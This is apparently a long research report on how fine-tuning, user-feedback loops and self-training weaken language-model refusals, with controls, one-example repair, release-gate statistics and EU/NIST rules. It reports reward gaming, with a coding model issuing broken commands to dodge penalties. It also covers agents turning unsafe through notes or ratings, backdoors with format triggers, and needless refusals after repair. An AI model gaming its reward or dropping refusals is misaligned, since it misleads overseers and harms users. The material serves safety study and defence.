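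The model also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Zero reward for silence had worked well in the simpler product, but here a similar incentive taught the model to avoid difficult tasks. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

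Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each time the model tries to trick them, it exposes a flaw that developers can fix. This is plausible for code that doesn't work. It is less convincing for flattery, which users reward, or for compliance with harmful requests, which pleases the person asking. Cursor tests each version for significant regressions before release, but its account describes no separate safety test and no limit on how much one user can influence training.

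Other developers want to train personal assistants on data from their use. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains an agent on its user's replies and corrections while the agent is in use. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) collects a day's work and updates the agent's weights while it is idle. How many users a bad update affects depends on whether each user has a separate model.

### What happens to refusals when models train themselves

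*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on self-training, in which a model sets itself tasks and learns from its attempts. The first compared several models before and after self-training, and all became less safe. In the second, safety declined gradually in two of the models over 200 training steps. The decline didn't require explicitly harmful content in the self-generated data. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

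Several of those models had never had full safety training, so they are weak evidence about commercial assistants. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tested three small chat models that initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training on reasoning tasks, they refused about 70–75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

Cho and colleagues' models, by contrast, stayed safe through training on mathematics and code. One difference is that the self-training models also generated their own tasks, but nobody seems to have shown that this caused the different results.

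An agent can also become less safe without any training if it keeps notes on past work and consults them later. In Shao and colleagues' test of a coding agent built on a very large Qwen model, such notes cut the refusal rate for harmful coding requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material rather than rules raised the rate to only 66.9%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only. Attack success rose in every model, for example from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o on a test of web browsing. Replacing the notes with equally long ordinary instructions had almost no effect, so the content of the notes was responsible. The notes describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. Including examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless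 requests.

These memory experiments are not fine-tuning, because the weights never changed. They still matter to a company that saves its agent's work as training data. If notes make the agent too compliant, its logs will contain more compliant answers, and training on those logs could make the change permanent.

In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a small amount of feedback was enough to make an agent unsafe. The customer-service agent behaved safely for fifty rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The test used only ten questions, so the exact timing is not very informative.

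### Controls for feedback loops

The provenance controls in the previous section, such as signing and lineage records, show where data came from. A feedback loop needs further controls because the model influences its own next training set.

#### Limits on each user's influence

Bursztein recommends capping how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight. If a user's first rating counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on, then 200 ratings have a total weight of

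1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9.

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would then have about as much influence as six people who each rated one answer. Fake accounts weaken this control, so the company should count ratings per paying customer or verified person where it can. It should also look for many similar prompts from different accounts.

Limiting each user's influence would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because a very large number of users probably pushed the model in the same direction. Preventing this kind of problem requires a limit on the total weight given to user ratings.

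#### A delay between collection and training

A delay before training on new data gives the company time to find fake accounts and faulty model versions before their data affects the weights. OpenAI needed about two days after the full rollout to conclude that its update wasn't behaving as intended. A product that retrains every five hours could release nine more versions in that time, each trained on conversations with the previous one.

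Delaying the use of feedback makes training less reliable because the data is older. Reinforcement training works best on answers from the current model, which the Cursor teams give as their reason for short training cycles. They expect stale data to make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm a delay prevents. A company that collects examples for supervised training loses little by waiting a week or two. One that depends on fresh data could delay only the ratings from new accounts, or train quickly but release slowly.

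#### A record of which model wrote each example

Companies should record the model name and version, base model, any adapter and system prompt behind each saved answer. If they withdraw a bad version, they can then remove its answers from their training data. The base model is the most important entry for guarding against subliminal learning. If a company uses another model to write training examples, choosing one with a different base from the model being trained should block most of this transfer, though not faults that are visible in the text.

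That option doesn't exist for a company's own logs, because the old and new models share a base model. The company instead has to test the model that wrote the logs, and leave its answers out of the training data if it fails.

#### A fixed reference model

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. If a company had released a new version after every ten steps of Liu, Fu and Ho's experiment, the loss of about 25 percentage points over 500 steps would have been spread over fifty releases, or half a point each on average. On their test of 520 harmful requests, that is two or three extra harmful answers per release, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Comparing the final release with the original model would show about 130 extra harmful answers.

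The company should therefore keep one approved version unchanged and run the same tests on it and every candidate. Bursztein also recommends a fixed set of examples that every new version must handle correctly. The set should cover refusals, flattery and anything else that users might reward by mistake, and it must stay out of the training data.

A reference model can also guide the training itself. Liu, Fu and Ho identified the less than 2% of internal features that seemed most responsible for refusals, and penalised training for changing them:

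objective = task reward − λ × (change in the safety features).

The change is measured against the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a safety score to the reward, with little loss of ability. The method needs access to the weights, and they tested it only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

#### Rollback

OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the harm, then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping versions that have passed safety tests, practising rolling back to them, and keeping a log that nobody can alter of every change an agent makes to itself. If the agent keeps notes, the company must roll those back too.

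After a company restores an earlier model, the withdrawn version's conversations and ratings may still be in the logs and could be used in the next training run. GPT-5.5 still had a habit of mentioning goblins after OpenAI had retired the personality that caused it. A rollback is complete only when the company has also removed the withdrawn version's data and checked any model that has already trained on it.

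## Restoring safety with one example, and testing a tuned model before release

A company that reverts a damaged model to an earlier version also loses whatever the new training taught it. The goal of repair is to restore the refusals and keep the new skills, and this can take very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, researchers fine-tuned models on harmful questions and answers until the models complied with nearly every harmful request, then restored the refusals by training on a single safety example.

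The example was a question about bypassing system security checks, followed by a short refusal. Training went through it ten times. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, but only because OpenAI's service doesn't accept a smaller file. The table shows attack success on 330 harmful requests:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
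| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Repair returned each model to roughly its original level of safety, which isn't always high. Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six. Training on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made the open models no harder to repair. The method also worked on accidental damage. Training Llama 3.1 on a harmless task, summarising conversations, had raised the success rate of attacks against it to 30.9%, and the repair reduced that to zero.

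The repaired models kept their new skills, with no score falling by more than 0.3 points on database queries, maths problems and summaries. But none of these tests included harmless requests that look harmful, so they didn't measure whether the repaired models refuse too much. One of the alternative examples that fully restored Llama's refusals was "Tell me something bad", answered with "I don't understand what you're asking for". Even such a vague reply brought back every refusal, which raises the concern that the model may be learning to decline quite broadly.

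### Why one example can be enough

The explanation in *Safety at One Shot* starts from the gradient, the list of changes that training on an example would make to the weights. For one block of weights, the gradient g of a safety example is a sum of separate directions,

g = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ define a direction and σᵢ is its strength, with the strongest first. The share of the gradient that lies in the first k directions is

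(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (the sum of all σᵢ²).

In Llama 3.1, the first 20 directions, out of thousands, held 92% of the gradient. A gradient this concentrated is called low-rank. Restoring refusals therefore requires a change in only a few directions, which one example can supply.

Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because one example's gradient can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens, so two other results are better evidence. The directions from a single general refusal overlapped by 75% to 94% with those from the average of 256 safety examples, so different refusals push the model in much the same way. Refusals also came back when the researchers skipped the training and moved the weights along only the first 20 directions. If the move was too small, the model kept complying with harmful requests, and if it was more than about 20% too large, the model began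 refusing harmless ones.

The choice of example also made some difference. A refusal about malware left Llama 2 with an attack success rate of 16.4%, while refusals of vaguely harmful requests left it at 0.3% or less.

This account fits the evidence from earlier sections that refusals on different subjects share a mechanism, and that a damaged model can often still recognise harm. It also suggests that the repair is no more durable than the original refusals, since the next fine-tuning job can undo it.

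### Mixing safety examples into the training data

A company can also try to prevent the damage by adding safety examples to its fine-tuning data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added 100 to 2,000 of them to 20,000 everyday instructions. A share of about 3%, or a few hundred examples, made the models substantially safer with little effect on their general ability. Models trained on too many safety examples began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses a larger share, 10%, and draws half of the safety examples from requests that were difficult for the original model.

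The choice of examples matters as well as the number. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 150 examples chosen to cover many categories and show clear refusals lowered a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.19, while 150 random examples lowered it to 1.48. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a small number of examples from one safety dataset sharply reduced attack success, but that adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm.

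Restoring safety usually increases needless refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers added many more refusals to the training data without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Raising that share may not fix the problem. When the developers varied only the share of general data, needless refusals moved between 5.4% and 21.2% with no steady trend.

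Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones seems to work better. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on safety examples refused 74–84% of harmless requests worded like attacks. Mixing in an equal number of these requests cut refusals to 30–51%, while attack success on one test rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. That is a good trade for most companies, although a model that refuses a third of these requests is still annoying to use.

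### Patches for models that someone else tuned

A company that downloads a tuned model may have neither its training data nor the means to retrain it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, propose a patch that needs no further training. They take the original chat model and find a direction v in its internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then change selected weights W of the tuned model by

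ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW),

which strengthens the part of each layer's output that lies along v. The setting λ controls how strongly. The same patch fits every model tuned from the same original, and the company can remove it like any other adapter.

They compared it with two earlier patches, SafetyLock and RESTA, on eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows the average change in points, where higher is better in every column:

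| Patch | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

These gains are modest. With the new patch, the models still gave harmful answers to about 41% of the requests in the first column, down from 49% without it. Three of the eight models got worse on average across the four measures. On models derived from a much larger Qwen model, the patch raised the score in the first column by 5.6 points but lowered it in the third by 7.6.

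The scores are also uncertain. Three AI judges labelled each answer, and all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. Relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi did not test the patch against attackers who adapt to it, and they designed it to repair a general loss of safety, without assuming a planted trigger.

### Repairs that make a model worse

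Repair does not always go as smoothly as it did in *Safety at One Shot*. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods, each used both to damage models and to repair them. Three AI judges assessed safety by majority vote on 1,900 harmful questions.

DPO, the preference method described in the first section, generally restored the most safety, although a different method had caused the most damage. DPO also noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. It was less effective when LoRA had caused the damage, which matters because LoRA is so widely used.

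All but one of the attempts to damage Gemma 2's safety had failed. When the researchers "repaired" copies that were still largely safe, three of the six methods made them less safe. A company should therefore test a suspect model before repairing it as well as afterwards. Over five rounds of damage and repair, Llama 3.1 was somewhat less safe after each repair than after the previous one, and its general ability declined modestly.

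The repair data is one likely reason for the weaker results. Zhang and colleagues used up to 950 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer only had to be less harmful than the other. A plain refusal is a clearer training signal. The two studies also used different tests, so they don't show that one example is better than 950.

### What repair may leave behind

The evidence on backdoors is mixed. *Safety at One Shot* tested the repair on one simple backdoor, and the repair suppressed it. With the trigger present, the attack success rate fell from 92.7% to zero on Llama 3.1 and to around the original levels on Mistral and Qwen. Souly and colleagues found that 100 examples aimed at the planted behaviour cut a backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, which could still be enough for an attacker.

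Other backdoors are harder to remove. Li and colleagues describe research in which some backdoors survived several rounds of safety training and others nearly vanished after the first. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also cites conflicting results, including backdoors in AI agents that survived further training on trustworthy data. No published repair reliably removes every kind of backdoor, and a company that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether its own repair worked.

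Safety examples could conceivably strengthen a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned datasets included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and a company's safety examples are the same kind of data. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data strengthened a backdoor most when it closely matched the poisoned data in task and format but lacked the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary safety examples have this effect.

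Repair can also hide bad behaviour that nobody planted. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) returned to emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they instructed the model to write its answer as a Python string, as if it were filling in code, 22.3% were misaligned.

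Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. A GPT-4o model first trained entirely on insecure code, then on 10,000 good examples, gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Dubiński and colleagues also revise a result described in the section on harmless data, where models seemed unaffected by training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled those teaching requests.

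### Designing the release gate

A repaired model needs the same tests as a newly tuned one. Microsoft and OpenAI run checks on their hosted services that can block a tuned model's release, but a company that runs downloaded weights has to build its own. A company that uses a hosted service also has reason to build its own checks, because the provider doesn't know which requests matter most in that company's field.

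The gate should give the tuned model and its base model the same requests, with the same settings and judge:

| Requests | Problem they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests from many categories | Lost refusals |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Needless refusals |
| Harmful and open-ended requests in the format of the training data | Bad behaviour tied to that format |
| Ordinary tasks from the company's own work | Lost skills |

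The harmful requests should include categories that appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the repair data. A model repaired with an example about security checks might refuse hacking requests but still help with fraud. The harmless requests should include some from the company's own field, such as how to kill a frozen process if the company makes software.

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows what the tuning changed, but the release gate also needs an absolute limit on harmful answers. Mistral answered 23.6% of harmful requests before anyone had tampered with it, so a tuned version could match its base model and still be unfit for release.

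The company has to test the exact model it will release. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained several copies of each model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. A pass for last month's model is therefore weak evidence that a model retrained on the same file is safe. They also found that the Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. The release test should use the temperature customers will get and repeat each question several times.

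A person also needs to read some of the answers, given how often the judges disagreed in Han and Takahashi's experiment.

### How many requests the gate needs

If a model gives no harmful answers to n independent requests, the highest true rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 300, p is about 1%, so a model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still answer one in a hundred. The approximation p ≈ 3/n gives 3% for 100 requests and 0.3% for 1,000.

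Results for single categories are much less certain. SORRY-Bench, for example, has only ten requests in each category, so a model that refuses all ten fraud requests could still comply with about 26% of fraud requests in general. A company that is especially worried about one kind of harm needs a few hundred requests on that subject.

Comparing two models takes more requests. Suppose the base model's true rate is p₁ = 2% and tuning has raised it to p₂ = 5%. The number of requests each model needs is approximately

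n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 585 requests, and a slightly stricter version of the formula gives about 590. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 780. With only 100 requests, the test would detect the difference about one time in five at best.

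This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. When both models answer the same requests, the company can do better by counting only the requests on which they differ. Here is an invented result for 600 requests:

| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 566 | 22 |
| Base model answers harmfully | 4 | 8 |

The base model fails on 12 requests (2%) and the tuned model on 30 (5%). Their results differ on 26 requests, and only the tuned model fails on 22 of those. If tuning had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 1,900 tests. With this much overlap between the models' results, about 380 shared requests would be as informative as 590 unrelated ones.

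A gate that blocks a model only when the difference is statistically significant will pass almost any model if the test is small enough. A better rule is to set the largest acceptable increase in advance, perhaps two points, and pass the model only if the whole 95% range for the increase is below that limit. If the tuned model were worse on seven of the 600 requests and better on four, the estimated increase would be 0.5 points and the top of the range about 1.6, so the model would pass.

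Repeated attempts also weaken the gate. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. If a team tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should therefore hold back a second set of requests and use it to confirm any pass on the first set.

All of these calculations apply equally to needless refusals.

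### What the gate misses

These limits hold only for requests like the ones in the test. The test would still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, and asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Some triggers are ordinary features of the training data, such as its subject or layout, so a company can find them by reading its own data. In one of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A tester who had noticed that all the bad recipes involved fish would have known to test questions about fish or fishing. An auditing agent with access to the training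 data can help find such patterns.

When a model fails the gate, the right response depends on the likely cause. If the company trusts its data and the damage looks accidental, it can repair the model with a few refusals and some harmless look-alikes, then run the whole gate again with new requests. If it suspects that someone planted records, it should discard the model and retrain from the base model without the suspect data, because a repair could improve the test results but leave a backdoor in place.

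## What public guidance and EU law ask of organisations that adapt models

Neither the main public guidance nor EU law clearly requires a company to test whether fine-tuning has weakened its model's refusals. The guidance, from national cybersecurity agencies and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for companies that modify general-purpose models normally apply only when the modification involves far more training than an ordinary fine-tuning job.

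### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

Two documents cover most of the agencies' advice on training data. In *AI Data Security*, from May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand explain how to protect the data used in AI systems. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including government departments, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

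The other document covers the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026, with the backing of agencies in seven other countries. It applies even to an organisation that outsources everything except the training data.

| | *AI Data Security* | Supply-chain guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Use authoritative sources where possible, and record every change in a signed ledger that only accepts new entries | Use reputable suppliers, and keep outside data on isolated machines until automated tests have checked it |
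| Integrity checks | Check hashes on download, discard data that fails, and sign the data used for fine-tuning or training on human feedback | Check hashes and signatures, but don't expect them to reveal changes that someone made before publication |
| Third-party models | Get assurances from the developer about the training data | Choose models that come with a list of data sources and known limitations, and keep a register of approved versions |
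| Further training | Validate the model again whenever new data or user feedback goes in | Test each new version before approving it |

Some of this advice is stricter than common practice. *AI Data Security* tells organisations to check the training database's certificate before every run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the new version, which would help trace an insider's changes.

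The agencies also suggest that organisations require suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free of known compromised data. A supplier could honestly provide this certificate without knowing that its data contains poisoned records.

The supply-chain guidance says that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name a victim, so there is still no confirmed public case.

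Most of these controls would not address harmless data that weakens refusals, such as the booking-support messages in an earlier section. The supply-chain guidance links its other risks to NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, but gives no link for low-quality data because it is "not an intentional attack". The same gap applies to safety loss from an authorised fine-tuning job.

The advice on testing comes closer. The supply-chain guidance warns that fine-tuned models have a higher risk of drift, and both documents call for new tests after new training. But the tests are meant to show that the model behaves as expected, and the organisation decides what to expect. A firm that tests only whether its support assistant explains invoices correctly could follow this advice and release a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

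### NIST's unfinished overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a selection from it adapted to one kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of an overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, as material for a workshop. NIST says that the overlays are voluntary and that organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

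The outline explains eleven sample controls. These are the ones most relevant to training data and access:

| Control | What it means for a training pipeline |
|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Each person, program and training pipeline can reach only the data, model files and computing power it needs, and programs don't share accounts |
| Baseline configuration (CM-02) | The organisation keeps an approved record of its data pipeline, software and model settings |
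| Impact analyses (CM-04) | The organisation works out how a change could affect the model's behaviour, since even a minor one can alter it significantly |
| Threat modelling (SA-11(02)) | Developers keep their account of threats to the model, datasets and tools up to date |
| Quality metrics (SA-15(01)) | The organisation sets metrics and doesn't deploy a model that fails them |
| Real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Automated tools track activity around the data and model, and look for attempts at poisoning |

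NIST lists several dozen more controls as candidates without explaining how they would apply. They include provenance (SR-04), accepting inputs only from trusted sources (SI-10(05)), integrity checks (SI-07) and restrictions on who can make changes (CM-05). The controls most relevant to bought data are therefore among the least developed in the outline.

Impact analyses and quality metrics together come close to the release gate described in the previous section. Impact analyses account for the large effect a small change can have, and failing the quality metrics blocks a model's release. A company could easily make attack success rate one of its metrics.

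But the outline doesn't cover chatbots. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines predictive AI as systems that analyse past data to predict outcomes, such as who is likely to repay a loan, and generative AI as systems that create new text, images or other content. The outline's two examples are a model that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. Both learn from later results, so they have the feedback loops discussed earlier, but neither is built to refuse requests as a chatbot is, so fine-tuning can't remove that safeguard.

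NIST plans a separate overlay on adapting and using generative AI, which would cover support assistants, but no draft seems to have appeared. In May 2026, a NIST manager expected the draft on predictive AI that summer, a draft on AI agents by early autumn and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In late October, the project's page still listed the January outline as its latest document and the generative AI overlay only as a proposed use case.

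NIST's project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, because an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The proposed use cases are the same apart from this change in wording, so the new name doesn't mean that NIST has turned to more powerful systems.

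### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the model or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

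If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model is this powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes another organisation's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. According to the European Commission, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether

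compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

For many language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's sample models has 1.7 billion weights and trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10²³. Because P is the same for the original model and the modified one, a company would have to fine-tune all the weights on more than 12 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

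The table compares this with three much smaller jobs on the same model. The example lengths and number of passes are invented but realistic.

| Training run | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at the threshold | 12 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | All of it |
| 10,000 support records of 500 tokens, three passes | 15 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1/800,000 |
| One prompt with 160 graded answers of 500 tokens | 80,000 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 1/150,000,000 |
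| Ten harmful examples of 200 tokens, five passes | 10,000 | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1/1,200,000,000 |

The last two jobs resemble the experiments by Microsoft and by Qi and colleagues in which models stopped refusing harmful requests. They are below the threshold by factors of 150 million and 1.2 billion.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. Even the lower threshold is about 200,000 times the compute of the support job.

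Compute is a reasonable measure of how much new material a model has learned, so it suits duties about documentation and copyright. But it measures lost safety poorly because it doesn't depend on what the training teaches. One company could become a provider by training on trillions of tokens that include plenty of safety examples, while another could remove every refusal with ten examples without becoming one.

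#### Whether a small run could still count

The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the threshold is only an indicator, so a smaller run could in principle make the modifier a provider. It plausibly should if the run removes refusals from a model that poses systemic risk and relies on them as one of its main safeguards, because removing them significantly changes that risk, however little compute it took.

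The Commission doesn't seem to read its own test this way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become its provider only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. In its guidelines, the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand records has little reason to expect the Commission to treat it as the model's provider.

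Customers of hosted services are even less likely to become providers. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that when a customer fine-tunes through a provider's interface, control of the weights may help determine whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model. Customers who download the tuned model control its weights, but those who only upload a file don't.

The guidelines may cover small runs indirectly. One reason the Commission gives for the threshold is that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the provider's own risk assessment should consider what happens when someone fine-tunes away the refusals, much as Thinking Machines did before releasing Inkling. The Commission hasn't stated this as a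 rule, and it is only an inference from its reasoning. Such an assessment also wouldn't show a company whether its own tuned model still refuses, and providers of less powerful models don't have this duty to assess risk.

#### What a new provider would have to do

Even a modifier that crosses the threshold may not have to run a safety test. If the original model doesn't pose systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. It must document the changes, including any testing and its results, and apply the rules on copyright and training summaries to the new data. These duties don't set a minimum refusal rate. The duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks apply only if the original model poses systemic risk.

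The Act also requires providers to tell companies that build on their models about each model's capabilities, limitations and training data provenance, which can help those companies choose a base model. These companies can complain to the EU's AI Office if a provider breaks the rules. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply this documentation, but they must still publish a summary of the training content.

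### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It delays many of the duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. None of the changes that these firms describe lowers the threshold for modifiers.

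Enforcement of those rules began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes this as the end of the grace period, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

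The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These steps concern companies that develop models. There seems to be no public case against a company for fine-tuning someone else's model.

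Two new prohibitions come closest in EU law to protecting refusals. The July amendment added them, and they have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They concern AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the prohibitions cover providers who never intended such output if the output is reasonably foreseeable, users can reproduce it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent it reliably.

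The prohibition applies to the AI system as a whole, and its wording sets no minimum amount of training. A company that fine-tunes an image model and offers the result under its own name could therefore break the law if a small, authorised fine-tuning job removed the model's safeguards against such images and the company had no other effective protection. Microsoft's experiment with an image model, described earlier, suggests this risk is realistic. The company has a legal reason to test the tuned model with requests for these images before release and to filter its output.

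It is less clear how the ban applies when a customer does the fine-tuning. The original provider could argue that removing safeguards is a "significant technical modification", so it isn't responsible for the result. A regulator could reply that fine-tuning on ten examples with a few cents' worth of computing is too minor to count as significant. The answer will matter most to developers of open-weight models, who can't prevent anyone from removing the safeguards.

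## A worked threat model for one company, and how the cases compare

Tarnbrook is an invented company that sells a legal assistant to 400 law firms. About 12,000 lawyers use it, an average of 30 per firm. Tarnbrook built the assistant on an open-weight model, which it runs on its own machines. Four kinds of training input can change how the assistant behaves:

- **Customer uploads.** A firm can upload its own questions and answers, which Tarnbrook uses to train a private adapter for that firm alone.
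- **A purchased dataset.** Tarnbrook trained the shared model on 120,000 records, 30,000 of them from an outside supplier.
- **User ratings.** Lawyers give about 40,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a month, which go into a monthly round of preference training.
- **A nightly job.** A script picks the day's 500 best-rated answers and trains the shared model on them, starting from the previous night's weights.

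Every new model has to pass a release gate. The gate sends it 600 harmful requests, such as asking how to backdate a contract or hide assets from a court. The gate blocks the model if the attack success rate is more than two percentage points above that of the version it would replace.

### Five questions about each input

| | Customer uploads | Purchased dataset | User ratings | Nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
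| Share of the training signal one party controls | All of one adapter's training | 25% for the supplier, 0.25% for a writer of 300 records | 1% for the busiest account | All of it for the script, up to about 3% for the busiest account |
| Influence on the grader | None | None | Direct, because ratings act as the grader | Direct, because ratings choose the answers |
| People the model reaches | About 30 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
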